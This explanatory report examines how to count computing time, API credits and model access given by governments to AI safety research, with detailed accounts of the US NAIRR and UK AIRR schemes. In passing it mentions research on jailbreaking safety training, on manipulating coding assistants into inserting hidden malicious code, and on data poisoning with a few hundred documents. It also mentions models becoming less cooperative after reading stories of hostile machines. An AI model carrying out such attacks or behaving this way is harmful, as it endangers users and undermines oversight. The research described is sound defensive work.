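# Counting compute, model access and data as public support for AI safety research

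## What in-kind research support is and why spending counts miss it

Governments pay for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) with grants. They also support it in kind, by giving researchers computing time, datasets or access to AI models instead of money. One example is the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), which the government describes in *AI Research Resource* as a suite of advanced supercomputers for researchers, academia and industry. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, takes applications for time on the machines. UKRI's call *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, last updated in October 2026, provides no funding, but a successful project gets up to 10,000 hours of processor time to use within three months.

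Suppose a university team wins such an award and uses it to study how attackers can trick a language model into ignoring its safety training. Someone who later adds up public spending on AI safety from lists of grants will find no grant to this team and will enter zero. Yet a commercial cloud company would have charged the team for those 10,000 hours. They are enough to keep four or five processors busy day and night for the whole three months, or to occupy all 5,448 processors of Isambard-AI, the larger British machine, for a little under two hours.

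This kind of support is common enough to matter. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects on AIRR in its first phase, which was funded by £250 million of public investment. It also describes a survey by the consultancy Technopolis, in which national facilities supplied just under a third of the advanced computing that academics use. The true share may be lower, because the survey probably over-represented people who already use those facilities.

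### The basic terms

An allocation is a fixed amount of computing time or credit that a scheme awards to a research project. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed for drawing images that now does most of the computing in AI, because it can carry out many small calculations at once. GPU-hours don't reflect the speed of the chip, so hours on old and new machines can't be added together without a conversion. To deal with this, Technopolis used one model of chip, Nvidia's H100, as the standard in its forecast of British demand.

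Computing time does little to help researchers study a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Outsiders use such a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers, and they usually pay by the amount of text the model processes. API credit is prepaid use of the API.

In brokered access, a private company supplies the credits and a government arranges or distributes them. The clearest example is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme with 13 other federal agencies and 28 partners outside government. The contributions listed by NSF include $20 million in Microsoft cloud credits and up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. NASA's contribution includes datasets, and the standards agency NIST provides expertise.

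### Why safety research needs computers and models

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes its part of the work as understanding what advanced AI can do and what effects it has, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. A researcher might test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, look for inputs that get past its safeguards, trace the calculations inside it, or train altered copies to see which training methods produce bad behaviour.

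Almost all of this work involves running a model thousands of times, and some of it involves training one. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, explains in *Compute Cluster* that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, and that large models are so expensive to run that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced work. It offers researchers free time on a cluster of 80 GPUs, a private version of AIRR.

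Safety researchers need access to models as well as computing power. A team with a supercomputer can run any model whose weights (the numbers set by training) are public and study its internals. For a closed model, the team also needs the developer's permission, and API access lets it see the model's answers but not its weights. A government that wants to help may therefore have to provide computing time and also negotiate with a company, and these two kinds of help leave quite different records.

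Safety work is also often labelled as something else. UKRI invites proposals on drug discovery and climate modelling in the same call as proposals on algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, which many people would class as safety research. The team in the example could win its hours without the word "safety" appearing in the award.

### Where official statistics put a supercomputer

Most countries measure research and development (R&D) by the rules in the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a statistical handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The headline figure is gross domestic expenditure on R&D, the total that companies, universities, agencies and nonprofits in a country spent on carrying out research in a given year. Statisticians calculate it from reports by the institutions that do the research, called "performers", because performers know best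 what they used the money for and when.

The OECD excludes gifts of laboratory equipment and materials from this figure because no money changes hands. A country may compile their market value separately for its own purposes, but it should keep that value out of its R&D totals. The same reasoning applies to computing credits, although they are not laboratory equipment. The manual's general rule on prices also applies, since it counts a purchase at what the buyer actually paid, which is nothing when a researcher uses free credits.

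The OECD's guidance on free use of facilities varies by case. When a university occupies a state-owned building rent-free, statisticians may estimate a rent and include it to give a realistic cost of research. When researchers use government research facilities for free, the OECD judges that they cannot reliably estimate what the service was worth, and suggests that in some cases the cost should stay with the facility's provider. Time on a public supercomputer looks much more like the second case.

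R&D spending statistics do count the purchase of the machine itself. Statisticians record capital spending, meaning the purchase of assets that last more than a year, in full in the period of purchase, and they leave out depreciation, the asset's yearly loss of value. The OECD gives the example of an institution whose only research-related act in a year is to pay for a new building. The whole price counts as research performed in that year, and the statistics never record the building's later use for research. By the same rule, AIRR's first £250 million, so far as it bought equipment for R&D, enters the figures as a few large sums, and the computing hours used by the 414 university projects that followed add nothing.

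A second official series covers the same money from the funder's side. Its rules are in the OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the same manual. Statisticians search government budgets for lines that pay for research. They count purchases of research equipment and, if the budget shows them, running costs less any user fees. They again exclude depreciation. They also exclude a residual class of indirect support, because the OECD knows of no proven way to give it a money value that countries could compare. An official's work in persuading a company to open its model to researchers would probably fall into that class.

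| Event | R&D spending, as performers report it | Government budget allocations for R&D |
|---|---|---|
| The state buys a supercomputer for research | Full price, in the year of purchase | Full price, as budgeted |
| The machine uses electricity, staff and repairs | May count under the facility, if users pay no fee | Counts each year, less user fees, if the budget shows it |
| The machine loses value with age | Nothing | Nothing |
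| A safety project uses 10,000 GPU-hours for free | Normally nothing | Nothing |
| A company gives the project API credit | Nothing | Nothing |

These rules suit their purpose, which is to produce a national total that counts each cost once. If every project added the value of its hours on a machine, the total would count the machine's cost twice. But a national total doesn't show how much support one field received. The budget series sorts spending under 14 headings, such as health, energy and defence, but none is for AI or AI safety, and each item goes only under its primary objective. A supercomputer for general research is therefore never counted as safety spending, however many safety teams use it.

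Adding the estimated value of the missing GPU-hours to the official R&D figure would double count them, because the figure already includes the purchase. A count of support for safety research therefore has to be separate and built up from individual allocations.

### The five steps of a count

Such a count takes five steps, and each involves a choice that can change the total.

1. Record the quantity. This means GPU-hours, credits or model accounts in their own units, before anyone converts them into money. The amount that a scheme awarded and the amount that the project used need separate entries. Some schemes must already keep both: UKRI offers extra hours only to projects that have used more than 90% of their first award.

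2. Price it. An hour can be worth its share of what the machine cost, or what a commercial cloud would charge, or something else again. Funders do not always need a price. UKRI needs one for companies, because it caps the compute they receive at between 25% and 70% of a project's eligible costs, depending on the size of the firm and the kind of research. Academic applicants do not have to state their costs at all.

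3. Name the giver. For hours on Isambard-AI the candidates include the ministry that paid for the machine, the University of Bristol, which operates it, and UKRI, which runs the competition. With brokered access there is a company to consider as well. The rule that decides who gets the credit is called attribution.

4. Decide the safety share, the fraction of the allocation that counts as support for AI safety research. It is 100% for the team that studies attacks on safety training. It is much harder to settle for a project that builds a medical model and spends some of its hours checking whether the model is reliable.

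5. Remove double counting. The same credits may turn up in a company's announcement, in an agency's programme total and in a university's annual report. The OECD meets this problem with grants that pass through an intermediary, and its solution is that the intermediary leaves the money out of its own R&D totals.

For a single allocation, the arithmetic is

value = quantity used × price per unit × safety share,

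and the result goes into the total once, under one giver (or in fixed parts under several). Take an award of 10,000 GPU-hours at £2 an hour, a price chosen only to keep the sums easy. A count that stops at the award records £20,000. If the project used 7,000 hours, and half of its work concerned safety, the figure is £7,000. Neither correction is extreme, and together they remove about two-thirds of the value.

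### Two opposite errors

A count can leave out real support, as the list of grants did with the university team. It can also overstate support by including announced sums that nobody has used.

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million for AI safety research in the UK, spread over five years at $50 million a year, according to Carrillo (2026) in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the support consists of capacity from British cloud companies and involves no grant payments. There were no details at the time of the announcement of how the laboratories would share it, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). A count for 2026 that entered $250 million would include four further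 years of computing, and even the first $50 million is a plan until researchers start running jobs. Because the pledge is private, it belongs in a total of public support only if a government helps arrange it, and then only under a label that makes the source clear.

Pledges may also overstate the support that is delivered. OpenAI's contribution to NAIRR is "up to" $1 million, with no minimum. NSF lists supercomputer time and discounts from the manufacturer HPE as a "proposed contribution". Public budgets have a milder form of this problem. The OECD recommends basing the final budget series on what parliament voted for the year, but acknowledges that some of that money may go unspent. It assigns a multi-year programme to the years in which it is budgeted, so the whole sum isn't counted in the year of the announcement.

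Spending counts tend to miss time on public supercomputers because most of it is allocated without a price. They can also overstate company gifts, which are often announced in dollars and are easy to copy into a table at full value. The two errors might roughly cancel out in the total by luck, but companies would still get too much of the credit and governments too little.

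## What the US National AI Research Resource provides and records

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. Bates reports in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that an executive order of October 2023 had given the agency 90 days to do so. That was too little time to build a supercomputer, so NSF pooled machines that it and other agencies had already paid for, and brought in companies that could offer cloud credits, model access and software.

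That origin still affects the records. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for an organisation to run the scheme, defines a resource provider as a private or federally funded body that operates or maintains something NAIRR makes available. NAIRR itself mostly matches researchers to providers. Each provider measures its resource in its own unit, so even recording the quantity, the first step of a count, takes some work.

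### From provider to project

DeltaAI is a supercomputer with 456 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NSF pays for it through awards to the centre. According to insideHPC's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8M to NCSA for Delta, DeltaAI HPC* (2024), one of these awards gave the centre a further $9.8 million for DeltaAI and an older machine, Delta. The centre offers time on both through NAIRR.

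A researcher who wants some of that time submits a request of at most three pages. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a briefing for applicants, suggests spending about a page on the scientific goal and another on a detailed estimate of the resources needed. The rest covers technical support and the team's experience. The research must involve AI, all users must work through an eligible US organisation, and the results must be open.

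An award includes no money. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that applicants should already have funding for the research itself. A safety team with a NAIRR award may therefore appear in a list of grants, but the list would show only the money that pays for its staff, not the computing.

At least two reviewers read each full-scale request, in a roughly monthly cycle. They assess whether the project fits the programme's focus areas, the method is feasible, the team is ready to start and the estimate makes sense. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches the successful requests to resources. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the private partners, which could matter to a team looking for flaws in one of those partners' models.

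The committee can change the amount of computing or move a project to a different machine. Researchers may request any amount, but a good review doesn't guarantee they will receive any. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that reviewers judged about 50 projects favourably in the first round, but there weren't enough resources for all of them.

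Successful applicants hear within three months. Getting them onto the machine takes another one to three weeks, and they then have up to 12 months to use the award. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for the university's own researchers, lists three reports: updates of two or three paragraphs after one month and six months, and a three-page report at the end.

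There are three other routes. A Start-Up request needs only an online form and an optional one-page explanation, and gets an answer within two weeks, but it covers a capped amount of one resource for up to three months. Educators can apply for resources for a course. In a Deep Partnership, a company or nonprofit works closely with a research team on a project that interests both.

The amount requested is therefore a separate figure from the amounts awarded and used, and it doesn't belong in a count of support.

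### The units in a request

Applicants can state their needs in GPU-hours, node-hours, terabytes of storage, tokens, credits or dollars, depending on the resource. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and it often holds several GPUs. The sample requests that Michael and Middelkoop discuss show how much the choice of unit matters.

In one sample request, the applicants ask for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6, a machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center with four GPUs per node, which comes to 72,000 GPU-hours. The briefing lists only 48 GPUs of this type on Lonestar6, so the project would have needed all of them continuously for about two months. The presenters use it as an example of a weak request because the applicants cite earlier experiments that took 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours each but don't connect those figures to the total.

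Another sample request is for a course of 150 students that needs 3,000 GPU-hours on the Jetstream2 cloud system. Jetstream2 charges 32 of its own service units per hour for this type of virtual machine, so the request is for 96,000 units. Recording that number as GPU-hours would overstate the support by a factor of 32.

API credit is simpler because the company already sets a price. In a third sample request, the applicants estimate that a public data service will process 50 million tokens of input and 75 million tokens of output a month (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This would cost $1,375 a month at the prices quoted for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which are $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The applicants wrote $1,335, a small error, and asked for $16,000 for the year. The briefing marks the request as excellent.

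### What the partners offered

NSF publishes a list of what each partner committed during the pilot. It has entries for 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations, and they describe their contributions in at least five different ways.

| How the contribution is stated | Partners | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 7 | Nvidia, $30 million; Microsoft, $20 million; Datavant, $2.6 million; Vocareum, $2.4 million; OpenAI, up to $1.25 million in two parts; Omidyar Network, $500,000; OpenMined, up to $500,000 |
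| In GPU-hours | 2 | Voltage Park, 1 million; EleutherAI, 100,000 |
| In projects, people or grants | 4 | Amazon Web Services, at least 20 projects; Anthropic, 10 researchers; Groq, up to 10 teams; Hugging Face, 100 computing grants |
| As a computing speed | 1 | Cerebras, up to four exaflops |
| With no overall quantity | 14 | Google, Meta, IBM, Intel, AMD, HPE and eight others |

The dollar amounts add up to $57.25 million, 87% of it from Nvidia and Microsoft. The total includes $1.75 million in "up to" amounts from OpenAI and OpenMined, so the firm pledges come to $55.5 million.

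Only about $44 million of the sum is clearly cloud computing, made up of $24 million of time on Nvidia's DGX Cloud service and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. The other $6 million of Nvidia's $30 million contribution presumably covers the software licences, workshops and hackathons that the entry also mentions. Datavant offers staff time and software for linking medical records without exposing patients' identities. Vocareum gives 20,000 students access to online notebooks and cloud resources, which works out at $120 per student.

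Very little of what the National AI Research Resource provides is reserved for safety research. The only dollar amount set aside for that purpose is up to $1 million in model credits from OpenAI, and those credits are not only for safety. Safety researchers can compete with other applicants for the rest.

The sum also leaves out three-quarters of the private partners, some of which made large contributions. Voltage Park's million GPU-hours would run a machine with as many GPUs as DeltaAI for three months. Priced above $2.60 an hour, they would be worth more than any dollar contribution except Nvidia's and Microsoft's. EleutherAI's 100,000 hours are only for a research community effort to train a large model for science, so they are unlikely to help a safety project.

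Cerebras's entry cannot be converted into a quantity of compute. An exaflop is a speed of a billion billion calculations per second, and the entry doesn't specify how long researchers can use the computing power. Contributions stated as a number of projects have a similar problem, since a project might use $1,000 of cloud credits or $100,000.

The biggest gap in the records is in public support. NSF lists contributions from 13 other federal agencies but gives no dollar amount or number of hours for any of them. Some, such as expert advice and datasets, would be hard to measure, but NSF also gives no figure for the Department of Energy's offer of time on Summit, a very large supercomputer. NSF does not list its own machines.

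NCSA reported that 27 of the first 35 NAIRR projects used NSF-funded systems, mostly Delta, and the other eight used Department of Energy systems. All the computing in that round therefore came from the government, but taking the $57.25 million as the value of NAIRR would give the government no credit for it.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a January 2026 briefing by Dahan, Michael and colleagues, lists five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100 or closely related Grace Hopper chips. If all of them ran without a break for a year, they would supply 11.9 million GPU-hours, nearly 12 times Voltage Park's whole contribution. NAIRR projects certainly get less than this from the five systems, because machines need maintenance and another NSF programme, ACCESS, allocates time on some of the same computers to researchers in every field. A count would require knowing how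 each machine's hours are divided between the two programmes.

### What the public can see about each project

The programme publishes a list of awards on its website. Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot's first call, where safe and trustworthy AI was the top priority, were told that the site would show the lead researcher's name and affiliation and the project's title and abstract. By September 2025 the site also listed the resources allocated.

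That addition is useful because it connects a project to a provider. But neither the briefings nor NSF's description of the list mentions hours, credits used or a money value among the published details. A reader who knows only the name of the machine cannot tell a project that had 500 hours from one that had 50,000.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several projects that could count as safety research. One is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which uses DeltaAI and lets researchers study the calculations inside large language models. Another, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. This article, too, gives no computing hours for either project, and it doesn't name the machine the second one used.

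Bates gives a figure for one project, in which David Baker and colleagues received 5,000 hours on Lonestar to train AI that models how proteins interact. It is unclear whether these are GPU-hours or node-hours. If they are node-hours, as in the sample request for the same system, the award could be 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 5,000.

NSF says the pilot's staff maintain a database of allocated projects, but neither NSF's call nor the two briefings mention a version the public can download. A researcher who wanted to analyse all the awards could instead copy the entries from the website's "Previous Awards" page, which Dahan and colleagues recommend to applicants who want to see what others have received. The copied list would be good enough to count safety projects and sort them by machine.

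Assuming an average award for each machine would not be good enough to value the awards. The sample requests alone run from 3,000 to 72,000 GPU-hours, so a guess at the average could easily be wrong by a factor of five. The real numbers almost certainly exist, because a computing centre has to track each project's use to enforce its limit. Getting them would mean asking NSF or each provider.

### How the scheme has changed since the pilot began

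NAIRR had made more than 150 awards by October 2024, and in September 2026 NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Mann Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900 for the same period, but that figure covers research teams and educators. A researcher can hold several awards at once, so the number of projects doesn't show how many separate teams there are.

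The list of contributions is more dated. In September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop marked Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, three of the six private cloud services, as "on pause". All three were still on pause in January 2026. The $24 million of DGX Cloud time is 42% of all the contributions stated in dollars, so the meaning of the pause matters a good deal.

The briefings don't give a reason for the pause. The companies' contributions may have run out. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page warned applicants that some resources might leave the scheme once projects had claimed everything available. In that case the pause would be a sign of success, and the full $24 million might belong in a count. If Nvidia stopped early, the right figure is lower. Only a record of what researchers used would show whether to count the full amount.

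Summit is also no longer among the resources in either briefing, although NSF's list of contributions still includes it. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the federal side gained a secure system for analysing government data and a service for running large numbers of small jobs. NSF used to count 28 private partners and now says "over 25", which could reflect a few departures or just looser wording.

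OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing private data, has published a rare account of how slowly a pledge can turn into support. *Two Years In*, written shortly before the programme's annual meeting in March 2026, describes one main project from OpenMined's first year, now complete, and a first Deep Partnership that had only just been approved. OpenMined had trouble in the first year with delays and with rejections that left applicants no clear recourse, though it reports big improvements since. The post doesn't put a value on either project, but it would be rash to assume that researchers had used the full $500,000 in credits two years after the launch.

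### The Operations Center

In September 2026 NSF announced an award to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to set up and run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Mann Bruch, it will build a new national portal, coordinate the resource providers, and train and support users.

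This $35 million award is the largest sum of public money with NAIRR's name on it. It pays for people to run the scheme, not for computing. Under NSF's call, the center may not spend the money on its own research projects, on buying or operating the machines that researchers use, or on competitions to select new resources.

The center costs $7 million a year. NAIRR has supported about 300 research projects a year so far, so at that pace the center would cost roughly $23,000 per project, before counting any of the courses. Whether to include that amount depends on how computing is priced. If the price is what a machine costs to buy and run, a share of the center's administration is an extra cost of getting the hours to a researcher. Commercial cloud prices already include the seller's own administration, so adding the center to those would count administration twice.

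In June 2025 NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) extra funding to support the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine. PSC says each project gets a specialist in AI and big data as a collaborator, plus help from a wider support team. For a small group that has never used a supercomputer, this help might be worth as much as the computing time, but a tally of GPU-hours would not include it.

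The Operations Center could also fill the gaps in the public record. NSF's call requires it to submit a plan for measuring NAIRR's operations within six months of the award and to replace the current website within 12 months. NSF suggests that the new portal show research abstracts, scientific fields and institutions, and that the center track measures such as the number of users, the states they work in and the papers they publish. NSF does not suggest including hours used per project or the value of donated credits, but the center is free to add them.

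## What the UK AI Research Resource and other national schemes provide

AIRR is in some ways easier to count than NAIRR, because the British government paid for the machines with AI research in mind and most access routes award time in the same unit, the GPU-hour. Its support for safety research is harder to count. Safety researchers can compete in AIRR's open calls, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a share of the machines to allocate, and the official plan for that share gives no number of hours.

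### The machines and who paid for them

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the biggest part of AIRR. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) report in *Isambard-AI* that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted a large machine within 12 months, and Bristol proposed one with 3,000 GPUs. DSIT then asked for the largest system that the site's 5-megawatt power supply could support, which was one with 5,448 GPUs. If they all ran continuously, they would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. No real machine achieves that, but the figure is a useful upper limit for judging the size of an award.

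The money came from DSIT through UKRI, and the amount depends on what is counted. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware and its data centre at over £200 million, and the whole service at over £300 million including five or six years of electricity and staff. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* calls it a £225 million facility. UKRI says the government will have invested over £350 million by 2030 in Isambard-AI and its partner machine at Cambridge. It gave the same figure before it swapped one Cambridge machine for another, so it is best read as a round minimum.

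Until October 2026 the Cambridge machine was Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs and could supply at most 9 million GPU-hours a year. It supported over 350 research projects free of charge, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Its replacement, Zenith, uses AMD's MI355X chips. The government announced £36 million for the Cambridge centre in January 2026 (insideHPC, *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge*, 2026).

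Zenith makes the count harder because AIRR is only one of its two funders. According to the acknowledgements in *Placing the Control Plane* (2026), a paper on training AI models across several supercomputers, the other is the National Compute Resource, a separate public investment in research computing. UKRI doesn't specify in its calls how Zenith's hours are divided between the two programmes. Applicants can request the same 10,000 hours on either Zenith or Isambard-AI, although the two machines use different chips, so a record of an award should always include the machine.

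AIRR's official partners include the hardware companies AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia. NSF lists what each NAIRR partner contributed, but UKRI lists only the names. The companies may simply be suppliers.

### Who decides who gets time

The universities run the machines, but UKRI and the responsible ministry make the final decisions in the open calls. That ministry was DSIT until recently, but the current calls name the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

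DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets out how the government wants to divide AIRR's capacity. It describes a general track for short projects, a track for priority areas of science, and dedicated tracks for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that backs British AI start-ups. AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit each decide who uses the computing time on their own track.

The operator may also have a share. Workshop slides published by STFC (2024), one of UKRI's research councils, list shares for the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, where the machine stands. The slides also cover Isambard 3, a smaller computer on the same site, so these shares may not be of Isambard-AI. Even so, not all of the 47.7 million hours may be available to AIRR users.

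In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), DSIT seeks a site for a new £750 million machine that will expand the scheme. The first part is due in early 2028. The host will run the machine, but DSIT will keep control by setting the rules on who can use it.

Demand currently far exceeds supply. In mid-2026, McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Isambard-AI, said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Node to Node* podcast that the machine was always full and every call was heavily oversubscribed. It had up to 4,000 users and about 1,000 projects. Giving time to a safety project therefore leaves less for other projects.

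### The routes and their sizes

Two routes to AIRR were open in December 2026, Gateway and Rapid Access. Both take applications at any time.

| Route | Who can apply | Size of award | Time to use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | UK companies of small or medium size | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Open |
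| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | Closed 17 July 2026 |
| Cloud pilot | UK companies of small or medium size | Up to £400,000 in cloud credits | Not stated | Closed 24 July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | Selected UK start-ups | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Not stated | First round closed |

All of these are free to the user, but none includes a grant, and companies have to pay the rest of their project's costs themselves.

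A member of the delivery team reviews each Gateway application and puts it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI allocates the available time, starting with the top tier and using a partial lottery if there isn't enough. New users get priority. Successful applicants should have access to the machine about a month after applying. Rapid Access is quicker, with a limit of two weeks, and UKRI mainly checks that the project is in scope and that AIRR would make a difference to it.

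The largest AI Open Access award is 140 times the size of a full Gateway award and would run 160 GPUs for a year. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of Isambard-AI's theoretical output for a year. That could support 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest, with some hours left over. The call also uses a partial lottery. Applicants review up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who submits reviews late or not at all is rejected automatically.

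The call replaced smaller ones. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, a call for the Innovator route, offered each project 50,000 to 150,000 hours from a total of 2 million and closed in January 2026. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered between 200,000 and 1 million hours and closed in December 2025. The operator's guide, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, still lists AI Open Access as a route with fixed deadlines, so there may well be another round.

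UKRI and BIST reserve the right to pause AI Open Access projects, including those with large awards, when a high-priority project or an urgent national need requires the machine. They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling. A project that loses several weeks this way might not use all the hours it was awarded.

The cloud pilot awards credits in pounds, so counting them requires no conversion from GPU-hours, unlike the other awards. The UK government planned to select about 20 projects through its *Cloud access call* (2026), which meant it could award at most around £8 million. Companies had one week to apply. STFC's Hartree Centre distributes the credits and lends software engineers to projects that need them, and the £8 million presumably doesn't include the engineers' time.

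Holders of Turing AI Pioneer fellowships have dedicated access to AIRR, but according to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, they must first request 10,000 hours through Gateway to learn the system. Those hours could easily be counted twice, under Gateway and again under the fellowship.

### Whether any route names AI safety

Safety was part of the original case for Isambard-AI. The government announced the machine in autumn 2023, just before hosting an international summit on AI safety. The following spring, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote that research on AI safety and trustworthiness was a priority for AIRR.

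No route in the table lists AI safety as a priority. AI Open Access was for engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". The 2025 science call had much the same list. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), an earlier call for university and public research groups, included both fundamental AI research (with an emphasis on AI that acts in the physical world) and AI for defence and national security. Neither is a safety theme, though some safety projects could have fitted under them.

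Gateway comes closest to covering AI safety research. UKRI suggests work on algorithms that resist adversarial attacks or clearly explain their decisions, and on detecting bias and protecting privacy. It asks reviewers to look for a novel use of AI, useful outputs and a link to government priorities. A study of how to break a language model's safeguards could plausibly meet these criteria.

Gateway awards are far too small to train a large model from scratch, though they are plenty for many experiments on existing models. With the one-off 50% top-up, a project can reach 15,000 GPU hours, enough to run about seven GPUs for three months. A researcher may submit any number of applications, but each must be for a standalone project, so researchers can't combine several awards into one large allocation.

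A university team that needed 100,000 hours for safety research would have had to apply through AI Open Access, where the first criterion was how well the project matched the priority areas. The best fit was probably AI for scientific discovery, since it included new algorithms and software tools. If the team won, its safety work would be recorded as science. The scoring favoured specific areas, although Emma Hindley, the official in charge of AIRR, said on the podcast that the scheme "is not about advancing specific areas", which is fair as a description of who may apply.

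So the priority given to safety in 2024 has not carried over into the open calls. It seems instead to have become AISI's job.

### The AI Security Institute's share

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was among the intended users of Isambard-AI from early on. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on the machine's security, notes that Isambard-AI must support the institute's mission as well as ordinary research, which adds requirements for cybersecurity and access control.

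In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT turned this into a guarantee, promising AISI a dedicated track with sustained capacity for evaluating models, red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses) and analysing the risks of the most advanced systems. It did not specify a number of hours or a percentage.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the exascale supercomputing programme. This is the only compute figure in pounds, but it is misleading as a measure of support for safety research because it is the value of the programmes, which AISI shares with thousands of other users. Priority access puts AISI near the front of the queue, and it can't be converted into money without knowing how much compute AISI used. The institute gives its own funding as £66 million a year, so counting £1.5 billion as support for safety research would credit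 it with computing worth more than 20 times its annual budget.

AISI's actual share of Isambard-AI could greatly affect any total for safety computing. Each 1% of the machine would provide up to 477,000 GPU-hours a year, equal to nearly 48 full Gateway awards. A 10% share would be more than half the size of the whole AI Open Access budget. These percentages are only illustrations, but they suggest that even a careful count of safety projects in the open calls could miss most of the safety computing on the machine.

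There is good evidence that AISI does use it, as the podcast describes two AISI projects. In one, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the text that a model learns from. They found that a few hundred documents were enough, which surprised McIntosh-Smith. The other studied how a model is affected by the examples of AI behaviour it reads during pre-training, the first main stage of training. Hindley explained that a model became less cooperative when shown stories of hostile machines and more cooperative when shown helpful ones. Both projects concern pre-training, which a researcher can't study just by sending questions to a finished model.

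Researchers outside the institute can sometimes use its share too. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded safety group, thanks AISI for access to Isambard-AI and says the work was possible only because of it. The group also used API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The acknowledgements don't give the compute hours or the value of the credits.

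This is one case, and it doesn't show how a group gets such access. The government's *AI Research Resource* page lists Gateway and Rapid Access but no application route through AISI, so a researcher relying on that page would not find one. Geodesic may have had an existing relationship with the institute, or AISI may have invited proposals. AISI could clear up much of this by publishing each year how many GPU-hours its own staff used and how many it passed on to others.

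### Compute for start-ups

The Sovereign AI Unit's track is better documented. The unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. The University of Bristol says each start-up can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. That is 50 times the Rapid Access limit. The first announcement named six companies that would get computing time: Prima Mente, Doubleword, Cosine, Cursive, Odyssey and Twig. A seventh, Callosum, was to receive the unit's first equity investment.

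If each of the six companies had the maximum award, together they could use 6 million hours, about an eighth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Their actual awards may be smaller. Judging by the university's short descriptions, their work includes brain disease, coding assistants and microbe design, and none is a safety company.

Safety firms could qualify for AIRR access. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* includes "trust & assurance" among the focus areas, which could cover a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, but could equally cover one that helps banks comply with regulations. The unit also runs a procurement scheme with a challenge on the safe use of AI agents, but this leads to government contracts paid in money, which belong in an ordinary spending count.

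The unit's track has also served academics. *Design Space of Self-Consistent Electrostatic Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper on modelling the forces between atoms, acknowledges Sovereign AI for time on Isambard-AI. The unit's hours therefore should not all be counted as support for business.

### Public computing time elsewhere in Europe

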